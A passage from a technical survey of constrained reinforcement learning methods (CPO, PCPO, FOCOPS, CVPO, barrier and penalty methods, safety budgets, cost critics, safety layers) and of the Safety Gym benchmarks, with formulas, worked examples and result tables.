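with u = gᵀH⁻¹g, v = gᵀH⁻¹b and w = bᵀH⁻¹b. However large the network, this problem has only two unknowns, and Achiam and colleagues give a formula for the solution. At p = 0.5 in the two-route building, λ comes out as 4/30, the same price that a Lagrangian method has to find by trial and error. CPO computes λ from scratch at every update, so it has no multiplier to lag behind the policy and no learning rate to tune for it.

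The same quantities show whether the limit is within reach. The shortest step to the limit has xᵀHx = c²/w. If this exceeds 2δ and the current policy is infeasible, no step in the trust region is enough, and CPO takes the recovery step

x = −√(2δ/w) H⁻¹b

which lowers the predicted cost as fast as possible. If c²/w exceeds 2δ and the policy is feasible, no step in the trust region can break the limit, and CPO drops the cost constraint for that update.

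Achiam and colleagues' policy for a four-legged robot has about 4,500 parameters, so H has about 20 million entries. CPO avoids inverting this large matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b through repeated matrix-vector products.

The resulting step may still break the constraints, because it solves only an approximation of the problem. A backtracking line search shortens the step until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence are acceptable on the recorded data. This corrects errors in the linear and quadratic approximations, but not errors in the data, such as a rare collision missing from the batch.

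Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by replacing the cost c(s, a) with a higher one, which they call cost shaping. In most of their experiments, they add the estimated probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A small network learns to estimate this probability during training. The agent therefore incurs some cost before it reaches an unsafe state, which helps when costs are otherwise zero almost everywhere.

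### What the guarantee is worth

If CPO solves its update exactly, the cost of the new policy satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage relative to the old policy. The proof bounds the error from using the old policy's states. If D is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, the policies' state distributions differ by at most 2γD/(1 − γ), summed over states. Each unit of this difference changes the expected cost advantage per step by at most ε, and dividing by 1 − γ converts that to a discounted total. Pinsker's inequality gives D ≤ √(δ/2), and substituting this produces the bound.

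With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the bound is uninformative. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, which raises the allowed excess to about 5,600, and set cost limits between 0.1 and 10. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 at γ = 0.99 would require a δ about two million times smaller.

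They also derive a stricter update with a much stronger guarantee. It adds β√KL to the predicted cost, where β is large enough to cover the worst-case error, and subtracts a similar penalty from the predicted return. If the first policy is feasible, every later policy is feasible too, and the return never falls. The guarantee fails if the first policy is infeasible, because there may be no update that meets the stricter condition.

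Even when the starting policy is feasible, the stricter update is too slow to use. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, β is about 14,000. A policy with a cost of 10 under a limit of 25 could move by a KL divergence of only about 0.000001, even if its surrogate cost stayed the same. CPO drops the penalties and relies on the trust region, so it can learn faster but sometimes violates the constraint.

### How well CPO keeps to the limit

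Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running fast around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrower strip. In Gather, it earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They used a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a humanoid on Circle only. They mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation, a Lagrangian method. To make the comparison fair, they gave this method the same trust region and line search as CPO. The main remaining difference was that it carried its multiplier over from one update to the next.

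CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every environment, and almost exactly at it with the point mass. The Lagrangian method usually ended with a feasible policy but was less reliable during training. On Ant-Circle, its cost was acceptable until the ant learned to run, at around update 350, and then rose sharply before the multiplier adjusted. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could greatly reduce its return. These results mostly measure the shaped cost. When Achiam and colleagues trained CPO without shaping, it came close to meeting the true limit but was less accurate.

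They also trained policies with penalties fixed in advance. On Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost was too weak, and the ant maximised its reward while accumulating enormous costs. A penalty of 5 stopped it from learning to earn any reward.

Later tests of CPO have given mixed results. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) proposed FOCOPS in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* and compared it with CPO on simulated robots with speed limits. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, ran both methods on simulated robots with nearly identical limits. The table gives the average return and cost over ten random seeds.

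| Robot | Limit | CPO, 2020 | CPO, 2022 | FOCOPS, 2020 | FOCOPS, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1,406 / 100 | 1,030 / 121 (over) | 1,830 / 103 | 1,663 / 101 |
| Hopper | 83 | 1,167 / 80 | 876 / 77 | 1,953 / 82 | 1,688 / 102 (over) |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 20.3 / 23.9 | 18.8 / 42.1 (over) | 31.9 / 25.3 (over) | 28.2 / 26.5 (over) |
| Humanoid | 20 | 3,953 / 15.8 | 327 / 26.1 (over) | 4,530 / 18.6 | 543 / 20.04 (over) |

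CPO met all four limits in the 2020 tests but only one in the 2022 tests. Its return on Humanoid was twelve times higher in the earlier tests, which suggests that the two groups used quite different settings or lengths of training. FOCOPS had a higher return than CPO on every robot in both sets of tests, so their ranking by return is more trustworthy than the claim that either method is safe.

CPO does worse when the robot has to steer around obstacles. In *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) found that CPO failed to meet the cost limit on tasks where a robot has to reach a goal or press buttons. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured average costs of 26.5 and 30.3 for CPO on two goal-reaching tasks with a limit of 25.

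Zhang, Vuong and Ross attribute CPO's violations to errors from sampling, from the linear and quadratic approximations, and from the conjugate gradient method. Most of CPO's successors try to remove the last two kinds of error or recover better from them. MACPO instead extends CPO to several agents.

### Improving first and projecting afterwards

CPO handles reward and cost in a single problem, which has no solution when the limit is out of reach. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split it in two. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step that ignores cost. If the predicted cost is then too high, it moves to the closest policy that meets the limit. (*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization*, a paper from 2026, uses the same abbreviation for a different method.)

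From p = 0.8 in the two-route building, PCPO moves to 0.9 and then projects back to 0.5 in one update, while CPO needed three. But this projection takes p well outside the trust region, where predictions are less reliable. It works in the building because the cost is exactly linear in p, which is not guaranteed with a neural network. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this problem. It is the same as CPO's for a feasible policy, but for an infeasible one the possible excess grows with the size of the current violation.

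The PCPO experiments used Circle, Gather and two traffic simulations, whose constraints limited how long lights stayed red and how long human drivers moved slowly. On average, PCPO had about 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. For the same reward on Point-Circle, it had 66 times fewer violations than CPO. These runs used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. The smaller δ makes the linear approximation more accurate.

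PCPO did much worse in the 2022 tests by Yang, Ji and colleagues. It exceeded the cost limit on four of five robots, reaching 175 on Ant, where the limit was 103, and 74 on Swimmer, where it was 24.5. One possible reason is that the projection relies on a single linear estimate of the cost, so an error in that estimate directly affects the new policy.

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues considered learning from expert demonstrations but chose trial and error, arguing that people would have to label safe behaviour for every possible situation. This is a reasonable objection to learning from demonstrations alone, but a weaker one to using them to find a feasible first policy, which CPO's stricter update needs and random initialisation may not provide. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest using demonstrations to reduce the amount of data PCPO needs.

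CUP, the algorithm of Yang, Ji and colleagues, keeps the two stages but drops the linear and quadratic approximations. It first trains the network by gradient descent to improve the surrogate return, then trains it again to stay close to the improved policy while meeting the cost limit. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit in the second stage. Because CUP does not use the matrix H, each update takes less computation.

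They also extend CPO's theory to the generalised advantage estimator, a standard way to reduce noise by blending estimates over different numbers of steps. CPO used this estimator, but its proof did not cover it. The new bound is even less informative in practice, because whenever estimates are blended, it grows with the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

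CUP kept costs just below the limit on all five robots, such as 23.3 on Swimmer and 19.9 on Humanoid. It had the highest return on every robot except Swimmer, where two methods had higher returns but at least twice the permitted cost.

### Finding the best policy before fitting the network

FOCOPS begins by ignoring the network altogether. Zhang, Vuong and Ross show that if the policy could take any form, and the current policy is feasible, the best update within the trust region and the cost limit would be

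π*(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp( (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / τ )

The temperature τ controls how far the policy moves. At p = 0.2 in the two-route building, the limit does not bind, so λ = 0. A temperature of about 7.4 then gives p = 0.3. At p = 0.5 and λ = 4/30, the exponent is zero for both routes, so the policy does not change.

FOCOPS then trains the network to match π* as closely as possible, using gradients from the current policy's data, and stops when the KL divergence becomes too large. FOCOPS thus avoids both the approximations behind CPO's step and the matrix H.

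Finding the exact λ and τ is impractical in large problems, so FOCOPS keeps τ fixed and updates λ gradually, much as a Lagrangian method does. This gives up one of CPO's main advantages, recomputing the multiplier at every update, but the trust region still limits how much the policy can change while λ adjusts. On Swimmer, where the initial policy exceeded the cost limit, the rising multiplier eventually brought the cost down to around the limit. The method was fairly insensitive to tuning, with returns only 7.4% lower on average at temperatures other than the best one.

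CVPO, from Liu and colleagues, uses a similar formula but can learn from past transitions, which it stores in a replay buffer. It trains two critics, one for the value of each action and one for its cost. For each stored state in a batch, it samples several actions and calculates new probabilities for them, using the critics' estimates in place of the advantages. It finds λ and τ by solving a small convex problem. The policy network then learns to reproduce these probabilities within a second trust region. This stage resembles behaviour cloning, except that the critics determine which actions to copy.

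If the second trust region is smaller than the first and the current policy is feasible, the next update can still reach a feasible target even after a bad update by the network. This guarantees recovery, but violations can still occur in between. CVPO's bound on the cost after a single update is no better than CPO's. With a KL limit of 0.01 for the network, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to 1,500.

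Reusing data matters for safety because every new episode is another chance to cause harm. On tasks with simulated cars and point robots, CVPO reached the same reward as the on-policy methods with 100 to 1,000 times less accumulated cost. Reusing data was not enough to produce this advantage, since three off-policy Lagrangian methods in the same tests kept to the limit less well after training than the on-policy ones did. CVPO's main drawback is that each update takes more computation. Liu and colleagues also note that learning to estimate future costs accurately remains an important problem, and CVPO depends on those estimates in both of its stages.

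### Reshaping the trust region

CPO's trust region can contain unsafe policies, which the algorithm has to exclude using an estimate of their cost. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) changes how the method measures distance so that trust regions contain only safe policies. For this to hold for a region of any size, every unsafe policy has to be infinitely far away. In the two-route building, the robot would approach p = 0.5 in smaller and smaller steps, for example from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.37 and 0.41.

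The resulting algorithm, C-TRPO, requires no more computation than CPO. *Embedding Safety into RL* also proves that an idealised, continuous-time version converges to the best safe policy, whereas ordinary penalty and barrier methods converge to a slightly different one. The guarantee of safety throughout training applies to the exact update, but a real agent has to estimate its cost from samples. C-TRPO therefore still violated constraints in the experiments, though it had fewer violations than other methods and competitive returns.

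*Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* introduces sTRPO, which learns what to avoid from a second, deliberately unsafe policy. Each update reduces the overlap between the main policy and the unsafe one. The unsafe policy can learn in simulation so that a physical robot need not have the accidents, but this only helps if the simulator reproduces the relevant dangers. On Safety-Gymnasium, sTRPO had significantly fewer violations than seven other methods and competitive task performance.

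### Starting above the limit

Two methods from 2026 deal directly with infeasible policies, which are common early in training. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) computes a target policy that is closer to the feasible set, then trains the network to copy it. It avoids projecting the policy straight onto the feasible set because the agent may not yet know where the boundary is. If each update removed a third of the remaining distance, a robot at p = 0.8 would move to 0.7, then 0.63, then 0.59, and could revise its estimate of the boundary on the way. Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set. Even their simplest version matched or outperformed highly tuned alternatives. However, the gradual approach allows some violations during early updates.

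FCPO, from Sun and colleagues, replaces the hard cost limit with a penalty, while keeping the trust region. Each update maximises

surrogate return − σ · max(0, surrogate cost − d)

Every policy is now an allowed solution, so the method needs no separate recovery step. If σ is at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier, the penalty does not change the best policy. In the two-route building, any σ above 4/30 makes the robot move p towards 0.5 from either side.

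The penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, so it is awkward to optimise directly. FCPO splits the problem into simpler parts and solves them in turn, adjusting the weight on cost much as a PID controller would.

Sun and colleagues tested FCPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its average cost was within the limit on six of them, including Humanoid, where it had a return of 6,620 and a cost of 5.9. On PointCircle, the average cost was 13.7 but the standard deviation was 23.2, so some evaluations must have been well above the limit. On the two goal-reaching tasks, FCPO's average costs were 29.8 and 31.4, slightly higher than CPO's. Raising σ from 5 to 40 did not bring the cost of either task within the limit.

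## Penalties, barriers, safety budgets and cost critics

FCPO's penalty is zero until the predicted cost exceeds the limit. A barrier acts earlier, penalising feasible policies more and more heavily as their cost approaches the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, borrowed this idea from classical optimisation. Their algorithm, interior-point policy optimisation, uses PPO to maximise

surrogate return + (1/t) log(d − J_C(π))

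The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches d, and t controls how close the policy can get to d before the penalty becomes significant. In the two-route building, the best choice is p = 0.5 − 0.25/t. Raising t from 2 to 20 increases the robot's expected cost from 21.25 to about 24.6 and its return from 7.5 to 7.95.

### Penalties and barriers

Liu, Ding and Liu prove that if the optimal policy is strictly feasible, the barrier with m limits lowers the best achievable objective by at most m/t. The robot loses exactly 1/t. This guarantee covers the solution of the barrier problem but not the policies the agent tries before reaching it. In tests on three simulated robot tasks, IPO reached a higher return than CPO at a lower cost. CPO converged faster but stopped improving once it met the limit.

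The logarithm is undefined at or above the limit, so IPO needs a feasible starting policy. Raising t brings the return closer to the optimum, but it also makes the gradients near the limit steeper, as Belouadah and colleagues point out. The margin also shrinks. At t = 20, the robot's margin is only 0.375, so a small error in its estimated cost can put it over the limit.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces P3O, which does not need a feasible start. P3O uses the same kind of penalty as FCPO, κ · max(0, surrogate cost − d), but with PPO's clipping instead of a KL trust region. Like FCPO's σ, κ has to be large enough to leave the best policy unchanged. But a very large κ is risky because the worst-case error of the surrogate objective grows in proportion to it. P3O either raises κ gradually up to a cap or rescales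 the advantages so that one fixed value works across tasks.

On Ant-Circle, P3O had a return of 254 and a cost of 46 under a limit of 50. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 190 and a cost of 28, so part of P3O's advantage came from using more of the permitted cost. On Gather with a point mass, P3O's average cost was 0.51, slightly above the limit of 0.5.

P3O gives the policy no reason to stay clear of the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a small incentive on the safe side. If x is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty in their algorithm, IP3O, is η times

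- x, if x is 0 or more
- α(exp(x/α) − 1), if x is negative

The incentive levels off at α, so the agent gains almost nothing by going far below the limit. (Hazra and colleagues describe IPO as penalising only after a breach, but its barrier acts on feasible policies.)

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead extends IPO's logarithmic barrier so that the penalty is also defined for infeasible policies. It uses the barrier until x reaches −1/τ², where τ plays the role of t, and then continues it as a straight line with slope τ. It also adds a bonus for cost-reducing actions when the policy is near the limit. The gap from the optimum is at most m/τ plus the largest total bonus, so the bonus weakens the guarantee.

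The table compares the four penalties under a limit of 25, with t = κ = η = τ = 2, α = 0.5 and no bonus. The middle columns show how much one more unit of cost adds to the penalty at different costs.

| Method | At cost 15 | At cost 24 | At cost 26 | Cost where the two-route robot settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.05 | 0.5 | undefined | 21.25 |
| P3O | 0 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| IP3O | about 0 | 0.27 | 2 | 23.6 |
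| Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | 21.25 |

The IP3O result contradicts one of the method's theorems. Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O solves the original problem whenever η is at least as large as the correct multiplier. Here the correct multiplier is 4/30 and η is 2, yet the robot settles below the optimal cost of 25. This margin may be useful, but it has to be tuned. Hazra and colleagues used α = 0.5 for robots with speed limits and 0.1 for navigation, where the policy frequently broke the limit but earned much more reward. IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two of their three test suites and slightly more than the best method in the third. IPO found no feasible policy on the navigation tasks.

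### Staying feasible throughout learning

A barrier alone does not keep training safe, because a large update can jump straight over it. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, make the step size depend on the remaining margin. Their objective is essentially IPO's:

J(π) + η log(d − J_C(π))

The algorithm, LB-SGD, uses a batch of episodes to estimate the margin pessimistically and to estimate an upper bound on how fast the cost changes in the direction of the update. It then limits the step so that, ignoring curvature, the step uses at most half the estimated margin. At p = 0.4, the two-route robot has a margin of 3 and its cost rises by 30 per unit of p. The next step can therefore change p by at most 0.05, which would leave a margin of 1.5.

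With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs is feasible, and the final policy is close to the best one. Many earlier proofs assume a simulator that can start from any state and action, whereas this one uses only ordinary episodes. It relies on five assumptions:

- The designer has a starting policy that meets every limit with room to spare.
- Near a limit, there is always some change to the parameters that moves the policy away from it at a minimum rate.
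- The policy's log-probabilities change smoothly with its parameters.
- The policy stays random enough to keep exploring. Common policies with discrete actions violate this condition as they become deterministic.
- The network can represent good policies closely enough. Any shortfall adds to the final error.

The first three support the safety guarantee, and the last two are needed for the final policy to be close to optimal. As with CPO's stricter update, demonstrations could help supply the feasible starting policy, but the designer would still have to check that policy's cost.

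The guarantee requires a lot of data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the acceptable error, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a leading method that only keeps the average violation at zero. Halving ε takes 64 times as much data instead of 16. The bound also contains the factor (1 − γ)^−(10 + 12m), where m is the number of limits. With one limit and γ = 0.99, this factor is 10⁴⁴. No robot could collect that much experience, so in practice engineers have to find the number of episodes by experiment.

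Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD only on a small grid, where it stayed safe without the manual step-size tuning that IPO needed. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had earlier applied LB-SGD to Safety Gym robots, but with a learned model of the environment.

### Safety budgets

All these methods limit the average cost, so a cheap episode can make up for an expensive one. Sauté RL gives each episode its own budget and adds the unspent part to the state. If b is the remaining budget and c is the cost of the current step, the update is

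b ← (b − c)/γ

Dividing by γ matches the discounting of future costs. The agent receives the normal reward while b is at least 0, and a large penalty instead once b is negative.

Suppose an episode starts with a budget of 25 and its first three steps cost 10, 5 and 10. The table shows the remaining budget without discounting and with γ = 0.9.

| After step | Cost of the step | Remaining, undiscounted | Remaining, γ = 0.9 |
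|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |

The policy can now act differently in the same place depending on how much of its safety budget it has already used. A robot with a remaining budget of 15 might hurry through a corridor where a robot with 2 left should slow down. Unused budget does not carry over between episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth averages 20, which meets an average limit of 25, but Sauté RL penalizes it in the tenth episode.

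With an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability one, if any policy can. A real agent uses a finite penalty and an imperfect network, and it usually has to exceed the budget during training before it learns to avoid the penalty. The discounted budget can also be too loose when the designer wants to limit the undiscounted total. In the table, a fourth step with a cost of 3 would bring the total to 28 but leave the discounted budget above zero.

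Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, track the undiscounted budget and replace the average limit with a limit on the average excess:

E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0

where C is the total cost of an episode and b is its initial budget. Suppose the short route always costs 40 and the long one always costs 10. A robot that chooses by coin flip meets the average limit of 25, but its average excess is half of 15, or 7.5, so it fails the new one. In practice, the algorithm, UCP, uses a Lagrange multiplier for each initial budget and allows a small tolerance. It also learns the distribution of future cost, because the average alone does not determine the excess.

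Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested several versions on a task where a simulated car must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The results for a budget of 25 come from 1,000 episodes for each of five training runs.

| Limit | Budget in the state? | Return | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
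| Average excess, trained for this budget | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average excess, trained on random budgets | Yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Giving the policy the budget did not improve results while the limit still applied to the average. Limiting the excess greatly reduced the number and severity of over-budget episodes, but also reduced return. Training on random budgets recovered about half of the lost return and let the same policy work with other budgets without retraining, but more episodes went over budget.

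UCP had higher returns than every baseline on all 16 navigation tasks in the benchmark. Part of the advantage may come from its more elaborate critic and from choosing the best of several budgets for each task after training. No one has yet proved that the full algorithm finds the best policy. The figures are for trained policies and don't include violations during training.

### Cost critics that underestimate

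UCP is off-policy, and it cannot estimate the current policy's cost by averaging stored episodes, because older policies produced them. Off-policy methods therefore train a cost critic Q_c(s, a) to match the target

c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where s′ is the recorded next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. A Lagrangian method then changes the policy to increase Q(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a), without running new episodes for every update.

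*SafeRL-Kit* (2022) shows that the cost critic can also be used to impose a limit in every state. Wherever the predicted cost Q_c exceeds the limit d, the policy incurs a penalty of κ · max(0, Q_c − d), with a fixed weight κ. If κ is large enough, it replaces a network that learns a multiplier for each state, which the paper reports was unstable. However, if the critic underestimates the cost in a dangerous state and Q_c is at or below d, the policy incurs no penalty there.

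Such errors are systematic, because the policy favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently either 6 or 14, with equal probability. At least one estimate will be 6 three times in four, so if the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will average 8, although the true cost is 10. The error then spreads to earlier states through the critic's targets.

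*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared cost critics' estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes. The critics in both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method consistently underestimated cost. Both methods are on-policy, so the problem is not confined to methods that learn from old data.

Their remedy, MICE, stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited and adds an artificial cost to states that resemble them. It compares the current state with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory. If l is the distance to a neighbour, the added cost before rescaling is

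c_I = √( Σ 0.001/(l² + 0.001) )

This is about 3.2 if the state matches all ten neighbours exactly, 0.95 if each is 0.1 away and 0.1 if each is 1 away. The critic's target becomes c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′). MICE raises β when the critic underestimates the cost of recent episodes and lowers it when the critic overestimates. It also shrinks β over time so the estimates can converge to the true costs, though the convergence proof assumes a finite problem with a table instead of a network.

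The guarantee for each update is CPO's bound minus the expected total of the added costs. This improves modestly on a very loose bound, and the improvement shrinks with β. The experiments are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues report no violations throughout training on four simulated robots with speed limits. MICE kept to the limit as well as Sauté RL did and earned more reward. Replacing the memory with a constant extra cost lowered the return, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3 did, so general pessimism does not explain the benefit.

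MICE can only store unsafe states that have already occurred. For tasks such as driving, where unsafe experience is very dangerous to gather, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets. Demonstrations by careful experts would help little because they contain few unsafe states.

Lagrangian methods would oscillate even with an accurate critic, because λ still falls whenever the policy is feasible. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds a second multiplier, μ, that never falls. For each stored state, the algorithm tries 15 or 63 small random changes to the policy's action. It selects the one that best balances a small change against a low predicted violation, then trains the policy towards the changed action with strength μ. This extra training term disappears if no change helps, and returns at full strength when the policy becomes unsafe again.

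The tests covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. On a walking robot, adding the method to a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic raised the return from 921 to 2,831 and cut the cost from 27.1 to 1.5. On a car navigation task, the cost fell from 25.9 to 13.0, but the return also fell, from 34.8 to 31.8. On another navigation task, the average cost of 12.6 was below the limit, but the standard deviation of 16.7 means that some episodes must have exceeded it.

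SGPC uses the cost critic to choose its corrections, so it is also vulnerable to underestimated costs. The algorithm shifts all estimates by the difference between the critic's average prediction and the average cost of recent episodes. This can correct estimates that are too low everywhere, but not estimates that are too low in dangerous states and too high in safe ones.

### Replacing risky actions

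SGPC changes only the training, and the agent still executes whatever action the policy chooses. A safety layer corrects the action before the agent executes it. Dalal and colleagues introduced a widely used version in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). It assumes that some measurable safety signal, such as closeness to a wall, changes roughly linearly with the action over one step:

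next signal ≈ h(s) + g(s)ᵀa

where h(s) is the current signal and a neural network predicts the sensitivity g(s). The layer finds the action closest to the policy's choice for which the predicted signal is at most a limit D. If only one limit is at risk, the answer is

a_safe = a − g · max(0, h + gᵀa − D)/(gᵀg)

Suppose the signal is 0.7, the limit is 1, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the policy proposes an action of 2. The predicted signal is 1.1, so the layer reduces the action to 1.5, which lowers the prediction to the limit.

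The layer's network is trained on recorded single steps, with the safety signal measured before and after each one. Random actions can provide this data, so training requires no expert or rewards, although collecting the data on a real machine can cause harm. The layer's main weakness is that it predicts only one step ahead, so a fast vehicle may already be unable to stop when the layer first predicts a breach. The network is a small predictive model, so the method is model-free only in how it learns the task.

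Recovery RL looks further ahead, using two policies and a critic. The task policy is trained to maximize reward, and the recovery policy to avoid a breach. The critic, Q_risk, estimates the discounted probability that a breach will follow an action. If the estimate for the task policy's action exceeds a threshold, the agent executes the recovery policy's action instead. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.2, it would switch when an unavoidable collision is 15 steps away, since 0.9¹⁵ is about 0.21. The task policy is trained on its own proposed action paired with the outcome of the recovery, which reduces the benefit of proposing risky actions. Human takeover works similarly, with a person in place of the recovery policy.

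Before learning the task, Recovery RL trains its risk critic and recovery policy on recorded transitions that include constraint violations. Successful demonstrations alone are not enough, because the critic needs examples of failure to learn where failures begin. People can supply these examples by deliberately violating constraints under controlled conditions. If the recordings omit a type of danger, the agent may have to encounter that danger before learning to switch to the recovery policy.

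*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) also combines correction with a penalty. It first trains the policy with a fixed penalty on predicted cost, as in SafeRL-Kit, then treats the policy's action as a starting point for further correction. The penalty reduces the need for large corrections, and the second stage can still correct actions that remain unsafe. Both stages use a learned cost critic, so both can fail where the critic underestimates the danger.

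## Violations while learning from scratch

Researchers usually test these methods starting from an untrained policy, a network with random weights. It runs into hazards until training on those violations changes its behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release note for the benchmark, describes the aim as agents that stay safe even while learning, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

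### How the benchmarks count harm

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. The robot is a simple point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged robot called Doggo. Depending on the task, it must avoid danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. Ray and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, so a robot that stays within the limit has unsafe interactions in at most 2.5% of its steps on average. Users of the benchmark can choose their own limit, but later work has mostly kept 25.

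*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots, speed limits for walking robots, and tasks with camera images. On 20 navigation tasks, plain PPO ended with 1.3 to 33 times the permitted cost. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 14 of these tasks and CPO on eight. Of six speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on five and CPO on all six. CPO's weaker results on the navigation tasks fit its results on obstacle tasks in other studies.

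### Final cost, cost rate and worst episode

Ray and colleagues recommend judging a training run by its cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the total number of steps, as well as by its final policy. With a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They count all costs, not only those above the limit, because equal costs usually mean equal harm. A run of 10 million steps at a rate of exactly 0.025 contains 250,000 harmful steps, even though its cost above the limit could be zero.

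Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate has weaknesses. A steady run and a wildly oscillating one can have the same rate, and the longer a run lasts, the less early harm raises its rate. The table shows three invented runs of 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

| Run | Cost of each episode | Final average cost | Cost rate | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow starter | 100 for 200 episodes, then 15 | 15 | 0.032 | 100 |
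| Steady | 26 throughout | 26 | 0.026 | 26 |
| Erratic | 10, but 200 in one episode out of 20 | 19.5 | 0.0195 | 200 |

The slow-starting run has the lowest final cost, the erratic run has the lowest cost rate, and the steady run has the lowest cost in its worst episode, even though it is the only run whose final policy violates the constraint.

Real methods can also rank differently on final violations and on cost rate over training. Averaged over the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, the amount by which TRPO-Lagrangian's final policies exceeded the cost limit was 1.8% of plain PPO's excess, compared with 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian. But PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate, at 24.5% of PPO's compared with 26.5% for TRPO-Lagrangian. These differences are small and come from only three seeds per environment. CPO's final policies exceeded the limit by much more, at 59% of PPO's excess,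 though Ray and colleagues left out the failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues had used for cost shaping.

OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the open-source library's documentation, examines the spread of episode costs over runs of 10 million steps. PPO-Lagrangian had large extremes. The PID version reduced them, and Sauté RL had smaller extremes and more episodes within the limit. P3O violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian, at a slightly lower reward. However, the analysis discards data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which may remove some of the extreme episodes.

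### Eight tasks and 500 million steps

In their comparison for *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each policy for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as Ray and colleagues used for the point and car robots, with ten seeds per setting. Their benchmark has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. It simulates the physics on a graphics processor, with a peak speed 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium.

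| Task | Aim | What incurs cost | What changes at higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reach goals | Hazards | More, or more varied, hazards |
| Point Circle | Circle a fixed point | Leaving the arena, hazards | Smaller arena, added hazards |
| Point Push | Push a block to a goal | Hazards | The goal moves |
| Humanoid Velocity | Move forwards | Exceeding a speed limit | Lower speed limit |
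| Humanoid Height | Move forwards | Rising above a set height | Lower ceiling |
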